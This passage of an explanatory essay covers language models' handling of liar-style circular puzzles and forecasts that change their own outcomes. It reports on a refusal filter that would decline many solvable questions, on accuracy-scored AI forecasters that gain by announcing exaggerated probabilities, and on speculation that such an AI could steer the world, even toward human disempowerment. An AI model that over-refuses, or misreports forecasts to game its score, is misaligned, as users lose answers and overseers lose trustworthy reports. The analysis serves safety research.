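Bae's other measurements count against the idea that a model reports a paradox because it has failed to find the truth value. On the bare lists of conditions, the internal signal was also close to chance, yet the models seldom called those puzzles inconsistent. The signal appeared mainly in puzzles where removing the cycles settled the answer in a single step. Where the answer took two to four steps, the internal difference between the circular and cycle-free versions almost disappeared, but the excess of wrong verdicts was 31.0 points, the same as in the single-step puzzles.

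Three of Bae's predictions about internal processing failed. Bae expected the models to revise their internal state more in the late layers when a puzzle was circular, but found no difference overall. Bae also expected attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, to be spread more widely on circular puzzles, but it was spread slightly less widely. Finally, Bae expected the lists of conditions to resemble the cycle-free puzzles internally, and they did not. The experiment gives much better evidence about which puzzles trigger the error than about how a model arrives at it.

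The evidence also comes only from four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The prompt asked for brief reasoning within a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), and Qwen reached this limit in about a tenth of its replies. Individual answers were unstable: when Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the final labels stayed the same, although the average gap between circular and cycle-free puzzles barely changed.

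### Tests of other kinds of self-reference

Puzzles about liars have long been used to test language models, but many of them contain no circular statements. In the task "Web of Lies", the model is told whether the first person is honest, the second person says that the first lies or tells the truth, and so on along a chain. The model can therefore work out each person's honesty in order. According to *LiveBench* (2024), models were getting nearly 100% on this task by October 2022. The task's replacement added red herrings and questions about three people at once.

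Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, went further by including circular groups in which some people's honesty stays unknown while other people's can still be worked out. The wording of the prompt also matters a good deal. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt that only defined truth-tellers and liars led to circular reasoning and 52% accuracy. Having the model write the relations with symbols for "equal" and "not equal" raised accuracy to 67%. Bae's lists of conditions lowered accuracy, so the choice of notation seems to matter. "A equals B" is much easier for a model to use than two separate conditions that together mean the same thing.

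An older test, *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), uses pairs of sentences that describe their own wording. The sentences in each pair have the same beginning but different endings, and one is true and the other false. One pair begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is" and ends with either "sentence" or "is". "Sentence" is the penultimate word of the unfinished sentence, but adding a word to the end makes "is" the penultimate word. The correct ending is therefore "is", a fixed point in the sense used earlier.

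GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% on this dataset, where guessing gives 50%, and the other models scored close to chance. Paid human annotators with no special training scored 89% to 93% on comparable measures. Thrush and colleagues also removed the self-reference by asking about "the following sentence" instead of "this sentence", and most models still did little better than chance. They struggled largely with tasks like counting words. The scores date from January 2024, and they don't measure how a model handles a liar sentence, because every sentence in the dataset was meant to be plainly true or false.

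*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested language models on sentences that are odd for another reason. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, although nobody can sensibly assert it. The models correctly ranked such sentences between coherent sentences and contradictions, but their written reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule about Moore's paradox. A remembered rule can work on the textbook example and fail on other cases. For example, the rule "Statements that refer to each other's truth in a circle are paradoxical" gives the right answer for the liar but the wrong one for A, B and C.

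ParaSuite, a benchmark that Bin Chen and colleagues published in 2026, measures whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. Bae warns that if a benchmark contains only real paradoxes, a model can score well by answering "paradox" every time. The four models in Bae's study answered "inconsistent" on 64% of the circular systems that have no solution, but also on 43% of those that have one or more.

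### The strongest models

No one seems to have published a test of 2026's strongest models on circular systems with exactly one solution. There are reasons to expect them to do better than the four models Bae tested.

Training is one influence on how language models handle circular statements. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the characters talk about one another. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which is about training models to abstain, uses 80,000 such puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing. In one of them, Quillan says, "Henry is a knave", and Henry says, "Henry is a knight or Quillan is a knight." If Henry were a knave, Quillan would be right and therefore a knight, but that would make Henry's statement true, which is impossible for a knave. So Henry is a knight and Quillan is a knave. A model that has solved thousands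 of these puzzles has had plenty of practice with circular statements that have answers.

But this training could produce the reverse mistake. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version of the task in which every puzzle has a unique solution. A model trained only on such puzzles would never have a reason to conclude that no solution exists, so it might well invent one for the liar paradox.

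Strong models can also write programs. While making *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi and colleagues added many more clauses to a task about logical expressions to make it harder, but accuracy stayed high because the model they were testing was using Python to evaluate the expressions. The same approach works on circular statements. Six statements have only 64 possible combinations of true and false, and a program can check all of them almost instantly.

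None of this helps with the liar itself, because checking it gives no answer and the model still has to respond. The AI company Opper put "This statement is not true" to six commercial models and required a yes or no answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others chose "No", while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose "Yes". One argument for "No" was that the statement cannot be true because assuming it is leads to an impossibility. But this version, known as the strengthened liar, says only that it is not true, so accepting that argument means affirming the statement.

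Opper ran a similar demonstration with "This statement is false". The six models were split at first, but after exchanging arguments they all answered "False". The deciding argument came from the logician Arthur Prior, who held that every statement implicitly asserts its own truth. On this view the liar asserts that it is both true and false, so it is false. Prior's theory is a serious one, but many logicians reject it, and the models' agreement doesn't show that it is right. Both demonstrations forced the models to choose an answer, so they don't show how often a model would decline if it could.

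### What a filter for circularity would refuse

Suppose an AI system used a model like Bae's four as a filter and declined to answer whenever the model answered "inconsistent". At the average rates, across all 144 circular systems, the filter would correctly stop about 23 of the 36 that have no solution, but also about 47 of the 108 that have at least one. About two out of three refusals would therefore be based on a contradiction that doesn't exist. A refusal is still defensible for 36 of those 108, because either answer to the question is possible. But on the 56 systems with a single solution, the models wrongly answered "inconsistent" about 45% of the time.

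The filter would also let through about 13 of the 36 real paradoxes. A cruder filter that rejected everything circular would catch all 36, but it would also reject every solvable system in the set.

Bae suggests translating self-referential statements into constraints and passing them to a solver program, which may work better than filtering them out. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes this method for knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each character becomes a true-or-false variable, each remark becomes a condition linking the variables, and the solver checks the conditions directly. If the solver searches all assignments, it can report whether there is no solution, one, or several. An AI needs to distinguish these cases before it declines to answer, and a language model's answer of "inconsistent" alone is a poor substitute for the solver's report.

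Translating English into constraints is the hard part, though it is easy in the puzzles because everyone's remarks are short and complete. With accusations like Dean's and Nixon's, someone also has to check the speakers' other statements first. If a fact is missing, the solver can still try both possibilities, and sometimes the verdict is the same either way.

Bae's results don't show how often an AI would refuse a good question in practice. Bae wrote all of the systems, divided them equally among the four possible answers, and made every statement depend on every other, directly or through a chain. People don't often talk like this. The prompt also offered "inconsistent" as one of four labels and explained what it meant. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two witnesses to believe offers no such label, and without it the models might call statements paradoxical less often. Finding out would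 require giving the models ordinary requests, such as questions about conflicting testimony, and counting how many are circular and how many of those the models refuse to answer.

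## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

People seldom make statements that refer to each other in a circle, as A, B and C do, but they often act on forecasts, and this can also create a circle because the forecast then affects the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of traffic predictions. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. The opposite happens on a video site. If the site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

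Announcing some forecasts changes the chance of the event they predict. Machine-learning researchers call these forecasts performative. The question "Will the ring road be jammed at five o'clock?" doesn't mention truth or refer to itself, yet the right answer can depend on which answer a traffic app gives.

### When a forecast matches its own result

Let q be the announced probability of a jam, and let f(q) be the chance of a jam once people have heard q. The forecast is self-consistent if

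f(q) = q.

A forecast that changes the outcome it describes leads to the equation x = F(x) again, with probabilities in place of truth values. Whether the equation has a solution depends on how people respond to the forecast.

Suppose the traffic office opens an extra lane whenever the announced probability of a jam is 0.5 or more. The chance of a jam is 0.2 with the extra lane and 0.9 without it. Then every announcement is wrong, because an announcement below 0.5 leaves the lane closed and the chance at 0.9, while an announcement of 0.5 or more opens the lane and lowers the chance to 0.2. The most accurate announcement the app can make is 0.5, which is 0.3 too high.

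Now suppose there is no extra lane, but more drivers stay away when the app announces a higher probability, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.7q. Setting this equal to q gives 1.7q = 0.9, so q is about 0.53. If the app announces 53%, just enough drivers stay away to make the chance of a jam 53%.

| Announced probability | Chance of a jam, extra lane at 0.5 | Chance of a jam, drivers respond gradually |
|---|---|---|
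| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The second case has a solution because f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The curve therefore starts on or above the line f(q) = q and ends on or below it, and without a jump it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's theorem gives the same guarantee for an app that forecasts twenty roads at once, where a warning about one road sends drivers to the others.

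The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there can be more. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a start-up whose investors read the forecast of its success. If the forecast were 10%, 80% or 90%, announcing it would make it correct. The next section discusses how an AI would choose among these solutions.

It is reasonable to assume that f is continuous when many people respond to the forecast and each tolerates a different level of risk, because a slightly higher forecast then changes only a few people's decisions. Drivers and voters come in whole numbers, so f really moves in small steps, but this does little harm because some forecast will be wrong by no more than the size of the largest step. The extra lane is different because a single office makes a single decision, which moves f by 0.7.

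A forecaster who doesn't know f can sometimes find the solution by correcting past errors. In the gradual case, suppose the app announces 0.9 for a while and finds jams on 27% of those days. It then announces 0.27 and finds jams on 71% of days, announces 0.71, and so on. Each error is 0.7 times the size of the previous one, so the announcements approach 0.53. If drivers responded more strongly, with f(q) = 1 − q, the announcements would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 is self-consistent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem about models that developers repeatedly retrain on data influenced by the previous version. For suitable loss functions, retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model.

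### Forcing a yes or no

If the app must answer yes or no, it may have no answer that is likely to be correct, even when drivers respond gradually. Suppose drivers treat "yes" as a probability of 1 and "no" as a probability of 0. If the chance of a jam is 20% after "yes" and 90% after "no", either answer will probably be wrong. Continuity no longer helps, because the app can't give a probability between 0 and 1.

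With a stronger response, a jam might occur exactly when the app answers "no". If 1 stands for a jam and 0 for no jam, a correct answer x must satisfy x = 1 − x, which is the liar's equation. The solution, x = 1/2, was hard to interpret for a sentence, but a forecast of 0.5 ordinarily means that jams occur on about half of such days.

Letting the app state a probability helps only if the drivers' response changes gradually with that probability. If they all stay away when it is 0.5 or more and all come when it is lower, they are treating it as a yes or no, and again no number is self-consistent.

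### Morgenstern's doubt and the proofs of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. For a time Popper thought this effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences.

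Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a proof, and Herbert Simon published a similar one about election polls in the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. In their example, suppliers of a commodity decide how much to produce partly on the basis of a published price forecast P, and their decisions lead to an actual price R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast satisfies P = R(P), so it is correct even though suppliers acted on it. Simon's version allowed for voters who move toward the candidate ahead in the polls (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one behind (an underdog effect).

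The proofs refute the claim that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, but they are less helpful to someone who has to make one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast.

In the traffic example, suppose the app's designers assume that every driver listens, so they announce a 0.53 chance of a jam. If only half of the drivers listen, f(q) is 0.9 − 0.35q, and the actual chance of a jam is 0.71. The self-consistent forecast for this audience would have been 0.67.

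Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for optimism about some situations. Its "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while its "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, behaviour settles into a stable pattern, and a forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly without knowing how many people believe the forecast. When everyone is a tracker, a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one was available, because the announcement determines what people do.

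Markets can also fail to meet the conditions that the 1954 proofs need. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When people respond at a cutoff

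Real institutions often behave like the traffic office with its extra lane. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of some outcome falls below a fixed cutoff. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that even then a forecaster can efficiently find accurate forecasts, if the forecaster may choose among them at random. The proof does not assume that people's responses change continuously with the forecast.

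In this result, "accurate" means that the average error, outcome minus forecast, is close to zero. It must also stay close to zero when one weights the cases by any test from a chosen collection, such as a test that picks out one group of students. Accuracy in this sense is a form of calibration, the property that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

In the extra-lane example, randomizing makes the average forecast almost match how often jams occur. Suppose the app announces 0.499 on three days out of seven, chosen at random, and 0.5 on the other four. The average announcement is very nearly 0.5. Jams occur on 90% of the days when the app announces 0.499 and 20% of the days when it announces 0.5, so they occur on exactly 50% of days overall.

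However, the app was badly wrong on both groups of days when they are considered separately. No method could pass a test that checks each group separately, because every announcement below 0.5 is at least 0.4 too low and every other announcement is at least 0.3 too high. The tests in Perdomo's examples vary continuously with the announced number, so they treat 0.499 and 0.5 almost alike, whereas the traffic office has to use a cutoff and treats them differently. So Perdomo's result shows that a forecaster can be right on average without continuity, but it doesn't supply a number that is right for a particular day.

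One algorithm that Perdomo uses to find these forecasts keeps a record of past forecasts and outcomes. For each number it might announce next, it adds up its past errors, with weights that can favour similar cases and similar forecasts. A positive total means that such forecasts have tended to be too low, and a negative total means that they have tended to be too high. The algorithm searches for a number where the total is zero, and announces 0 or 1 when the totals point to one of those extremes. The designer chooses continuous weights, so the argument about a curve crossing a line still holds, but it now applies to the forecaster's own records instead of the public's behaviour.

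After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of its earlier forecasting rules at random for each forecast. The guaranteed limit on the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving that limit takes about four times as many rounds.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose the chance of an event is always 0.01 above the announced probability when that probability is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single announced probability then matches the actual chance. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number passes every continuous test, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, about the same as forecasting a fair coin toss. Announcing 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and announcing 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either would reduce the average squared error to 0.01.

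### How strong the feedback is

A Danish referendum in June 2009 came close to producing a yes-or-no forecast that defeated itself. Danes voted on whether a monarch's first-born child should inherit the throne regardless of sex. The proposal had plenty of support, but it also needed votes in favor from at least 40% of eligible voters. On the afternoon of the vote, a television channel published an exit poll that put the figure at 37.9%, so the proposal seemed likely to fail. Turnout then rose, the final figure was 45.1%, and the proposal passed. Andersen and Jensen (2010), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, report that some observers credited the poll with the result.

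Andersen and Jensen warn that this conclusion could well be wrong. Some supporters may have delayed voting because they expected an exit poll to show whether their votes were needed. Without the poll, they might have voted earlier. The right comparison is therefore with a day on which there was no exit poll, and the 7.2-point gap between the forecast and the result doesn't measure the poll's effect. The gap also doesn't show whether a forecast of success would have made the proposal fail, which is the other half of a liar-like loop.

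A change in French election law provides much better evidence that forecasts alter behaviour. Until 2005, voters in France's western overseas territories could vote after exit polls had revealed who had won on the mainland. The reform moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with the eastern ones, where voters never had this information. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east.

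Morton and colleagues' main estimate is that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points; other versions of the analysis gave 6 to 18. This knowledge also made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. In parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't decide a territory's own seat, they found no significant effect on turnout.

An 11-point effect on turnout is large, but it probably had only a tiny effect on the result being forecast, because the exit polls predicted the national winner, the mainland had finished voting, and the territories had few voters. In the equation, f was almost flat, so an accurate private forecast remained accurate after publication.

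A medical trial shows much stronger feedback. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warns physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. According to the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, patients at two hospitals in Taiwan were randomly assigned to a physician who received the alerts or to conventional care, and the alerts reduced deaths from any cause within 90 days by 17%. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, the risk of cardiac death was 0.2% with the alerts and 2.4% without them, according to *A large scale RCT study in Taiwan*, a summary of the trial.

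These numbers are enough to recreate the problem in the extra lane example. Suppose a hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk of cardiac death is above 1%, and suppose the trial's averages apply to a particular patient. If the system predicts 2.4%, the physician intervenes and the risk is 0.2%. If it predicts 0.2%, nobody intervenes and the risk is 2.4%, so no prediction matches the risk that results from it.

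The 1% cutoff is invented, and the figures come from one subgroup of one trial. The trial also measured more than the effect of a forecast, because the alert also gave physicians an instruction. According to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, the instruction read, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions."

Nobody in the hospital would mind that the forecast of death was wrong. The system could also avoid the problem by giving two forecasts, 2.4% with usual care and 0.2% with intensive care. Both can be correct whatever the physician does, just as a list of Nixon's false assertions is correct whether or not Jones's remark is paradoxical.

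Conditional forecasts work well when one identifiable person chooses the response, but they are less useful for a crowd. The app could tell drivers the chance of a jam if nobody saw its forecast, but Heitzig objects that this doesn't describe the actual situation, because the people who asked have now read the answer. The app could instead publish the whole function f, but drivers would then respond to the function, which would change the chance of a jam again.

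### Is this the liar paradox in practice?

The case for calling a self-affecting forecast a practical version of the liar paradox is that the two share an equation. Either can have no stable answer, one, or several, and an AI can't tell which from the wording alone. It had to check Nixon's other assertions to find out whether Jones's remark was paradoxical, and it has to know how drivers and the traffic office will respond to find out whether a traffic forecast can be self-consistent. Self-affecting forecasts are also far more common than liar sentences.

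But the predicted event has an ordinary truth value. By six o'clock, anyone who was there can say whether the ring road was jammed at five. "The ring road will be jammed at five" is grounded in Kripke's sense, because settling it doesn't require settling whether any sentence is true. If the app answered "no" and the road was jammed, the app made an ordinary forecasting error. A contradiction would arise only if the system also assumed that its announced probabilities were always correct, because in the extra-lane case that assumption is inconsistent with what it knows about the traffic office.

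The traffic loop is also causal, so people can interrupt it. The app's operator can keep the forecast secret, or the traffic office can stop reading it. The liar sentence describes itself whether or not anyone hears it, so it has no causal link to interrupt.

The traffic forecast also differs from the strengthened liar in that a bystander can get it right, whereas nobody can correctly evaluate the strengthened liar. Suppose the app announces 0.3, and a bystander knows that the traffic office will leave the extra lane closed. The bystander can privately forecast 0.9 and be right.

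In this respect, self-affecting forecasts resemble the question "Will you fail to answer yes to this question?", which the AI can't answer correctly but everyone watching can. The seventh question on Monday's list, about whether the system will release a probability below one half for that same question, is another question of this kind.

These forecasts therefore have the same equation as the liar paradox, but not its logical consequences. An AI that encounters one may give bad advice, but its reasoning about other subjects is unaffected.

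Forecasts that affect their own outcomes cause a different problem for a truth objective than liar sentences do. With a liar sentence, the Brier score has no value for a, the number that records whether the claim turned out true. A traffic forecast does have a value for a by six o'clock, and a developer can train on it like any other outcome. But the probability of that outcome depends on the forecast, so there is no probability fixed beforehand that the app could simply report to get the best score.

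## Which forecast an accuracy objective rewards

A scoring rule does not solve this problem by itself. Only a self-consistent forecast is accurate once people have heard it, but an AI rewarded for accuracy may settle on a different forecast even when a self-consistent one exists, as a small example shows.

Suppose a crowdfunding site announces the probability q that a project will reach its target. People pledge more readily to projects that they expect to succeed, so a higher forecast raises the chance of success:

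f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. If the site announces 0.6, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the site announces 1.0, the chance of success rises to 0.8. The forecast is then 20 percentage points too high, but the average score improves to 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

The reason is that the average Brier score has two parts:

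(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first part is the penalty for announcing something other than the actual chance. The second is the score that even a perfectly informed forecaster would get, because the event is uncertain. It is largest when the chance is one half and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The crowdfunding site can change the second part, but a weather forecaster can't.

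| Announced probability | Chance of success | Penalty for mismatch | Penalty for uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.30 − 0.1q, so it keeps improving as the announced probability q rises to 1. An AI that chose its announcements to get the best score would announce that success was certain while estimating the chance at 80%.

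### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule has the same defect as the Brier score. (A proper rule is strict if every number other than the true probability scores worse when the forecast affects nothing.) For any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response f under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet some inaccurate forecast scores better.

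The proof starts from a case where whatever probability is announced becomes the actual probability, so f(q) = q. Every forecast is then self-consistent, and some score better than 0.6, including 1.0 under the Brier score, where lower is better. Changing the function slightly, to f(q) = 0.06 + 0.9q, leaves 0.6 as the only self-consistent forecast but barely changes the scores. Announcing 1.0 now leads to a 96% chance of success and an average score of 0.04, while 0.6 still scores 0.24.

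Such cases are also typical. If nature picked a smooth f at random from a broad enough family, the probability that a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 was self-consistent would be zero. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, a best-scoring forecast in that range must satisfy

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − ½),

where f′(q) is the slope of f, meaning how far the actual chance moves when the announcement moves a little. At this point, the accuracy that a little more distortion would cost equals the predictability it would gain. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly one half.

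Since q is never more than ½ away from ½, the error can't exceed half the steepest slope of f. For the crowdfunding site, the limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20. An AI with little influence on an event therefore has little to gain by misreporting it. But strong influence doesn't always lead to a large error. In the earlier traffic example, where drivers responded gradually and f(q) was 0.9 − 0.7q, the best-scoring announcement is 52.1% and the resulting chance of a jam is 53.5%, a difference too small to notice.

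The scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad score if the event doesn't happen, so the crowdfunding site would no longer announce certainty. It would score best by announcing about 82%, and the project would then have a 71% chance of success. Oesterheld and colleagues' limit on the error is less than half as large under this rule as under the Brier score, but the site would still exaggerate the project's chance by a considerable 11 points.

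For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired by using a scoring rule whose penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the probability. But the AI then has little reason to be careful where the penalty is low. Suppose the slope is at most 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one point. An exponential rule that guarantees this penalizes a small misreport near two thirds about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the penalties must vary exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee, and they warn that an AI trained this way might forecast much worse near one half.

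With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie along a line, but forecasts of which of three candidates will win fill a triangle, so an AI can move sideways between forecasts that would score equally if they were honest. The proof constructs a response in which a sideways misreport shifts the actual probabilities toward a region where scores are better. When the AI's influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

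Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with randomly generated responses. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has a distance of about 0.10. Because the responses were random linear functions, the simulation can't be used to estimate how large a real forecaster's errors would be, but it shows that sizeable errors can occur without a carefully built example.

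### The same score, applied differently

These results are about which forecast has the best average score. Whether an AI learns to announce that forecast depends on how developers use the score in training.

In ordinary supervised training, the algorithm moves each forecast a little toward the observed outcome. Suppose the model forecasts certain success for the crowdfunding project, so q = 1. The forecast stays at 1 if the project succeeds and moves down if it fails. The average change is proportional to f(q) − q, which is −0.2 here. It is zero only where f(q) = q, so training lowers the forecast to 0.6, even though the average score gets worse along the way. This happens because the algorithm doesn't account for how a different forecast could have changed the outcome.

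Reinforcement learning can instead try various announcements and reinforce the ones that score well. Announcing 1.0 gets an average Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 for announcing 0.6, so the model learns to announce 1.0. Damani and colleagues trained their model with a reward that included the Brier score, but the model couldn't affect the answers to their questions. The same method could teach a model to exaggerate if its forecasts influenced the outcomes.

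Oesterheld and colleagues describe other arrangements that favour self-consistent forecasts. One compares the AI's forecasts with the best forecasts anyone could have made of the outcomes its announcements produced. An AI that announced 1.0 would do worse in this comparison than a rival who said 0.8 about the same projects. Another is a prediction market in which each trader is too small to affect the price much.

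None of this guarantees a self-consistent forecast. Training may never converge. In the traffic example with the extra lane, no self-consistent forecast exists, and small updates would make the forecast stay near 0.5. A developer can also reintroduce the incentive by accident. If a company trains several versions of a model, deploys them all, and keeps the one with the best total score, it will tend to keep one that makes events more predictable.

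Many systems would learn only from historical records, in which their own forecasts had no effect. Rubi and Johannes, who co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, point out that such data don't determine how a system will behave once people act on its answers. It might predict what will happen after people read the forecast, or what would have happened if it had made no forecast, since both kinds of prediction fit the records equally well.

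### Several forecasts that would all come true

Supervised training leads to a self-consistent forecast in the crowdfunding example, but there was only one to find. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run and depositors read the forecast. The chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if announced.

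Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives. A self-consistent forecast of q has an average Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. If the AI may also make forecasts that aren't self-consistent, it gets the best (lowest) score by announcing that a run is certain. A run then has a 94.6% chance of happening, and the average score is 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has an average score of 0.078.

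More generally, when there are several self-consistent forecasts, a scoring rule always gives the best score to the highest or the lowest. This is true even of the exponential rule that makes yes-or-no forecasts nearly accurate.

With supervised training, the final forecast depends on the initial one. Small updates move a forecast that starts a little below 60% down to 10%, and one that starts a little above 60% up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this case safer because the AI isn't pursuing anything, but whether the depositors lose their bank still depends on how the model was initialized.

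Safety researchers worry about this choice because people propose question-answering AIs partly to avoid having to give an AI goals. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted AI that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Its designers could ask it to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but it would then need to know what is better for humanity, which is the difficulty they hoped to avoid. If the AI chooses by accuracy instead, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and Rubi and Johannes suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or controlled by an AI.

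That last step is speculative. It assumes an AI that has enormous influence and deliberately changes the world to improve its score, and supervised training doesn't directly reward doing so. The bank run example needs much weaker assumptions. Depositors only have to believe the newspaper, and someone or something then has to choose between a forecast of 10% and one of 90%.

### What would happen if nobody read the answer

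Three proposals address the choice, and they give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose the crowdfunding project has a 40% chance of success if the site publishes no forecast. In the earlier ring road case, an announced forecast of 0.5 or more opens an extra lane, which cuts the chance of a jam from 0.9 to 0.2.

| What the AI reports | Crowdfunding project | Chance after people read it | Ring road | Chance after the office reads it |
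|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody read the answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A self-consistent number, or the nearest thing to one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The smallest self-consistent set | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.2 or 0.9 |

The first row is the answer to a counterfactual question, which is what would happen if the AI's forecast stayed hidden. A hidden forecast has no effect on what happens, which removes the circle and leaves a single correct answer that doesn't depend on what the AI says.

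Rubi and Johannes describe a way to train for this, proposed by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The operators hide a small, random share of the answers until the outcomes are known, and train the model only on those cases. Training then does not favour answers that would change the outcome if people read them. The method is slow and expensive because the answers the operators release can't be used for training. The operators also have to go without some answers they wanted. For example, a hospital that trained its warning system this way would have to hide some of its warnings about high-risk patients.

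Hiding an answer can also be difficult. Operators who want it badly enough may rephrase the question, and the reply can affect the outcome that the original question asked about.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. The objection applies to the crowdfunding project, because when a backer reads that the project has a 40% chance, its actual chance is 50%.

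The traffic office can still use this kind of forecast because it controls the response, but the backer can't use the 40% figure. So asking the counterfactual question means giving up a description of what will actually happen.

It can also fail when there are several AIs. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an AI that ignores the effects of its own answers about semiconductor prices but takes the other's published answers into account. In the crowdfunding example, one AI might announce 0.4. The other accounts for people reading that and announces 0.5, the first updates to 0.55, and the two approach 0.6. With a bank run, they could end up at 90%. To prevent this, each AI would have to forecast a world in which nobody can build such systems. That world is very different from ours, and nobody knows how to train an AI to predict it.

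### Releasing a number that stays correct

Bengio and colleagues keep the question about the actual world and divide the work. In their Scientist AI design, the predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible number, and separate software decides which number to release. That software looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for the event y in the context x. This is the equation f(q) = q again, with the predictor's estimate in place of the actual response.

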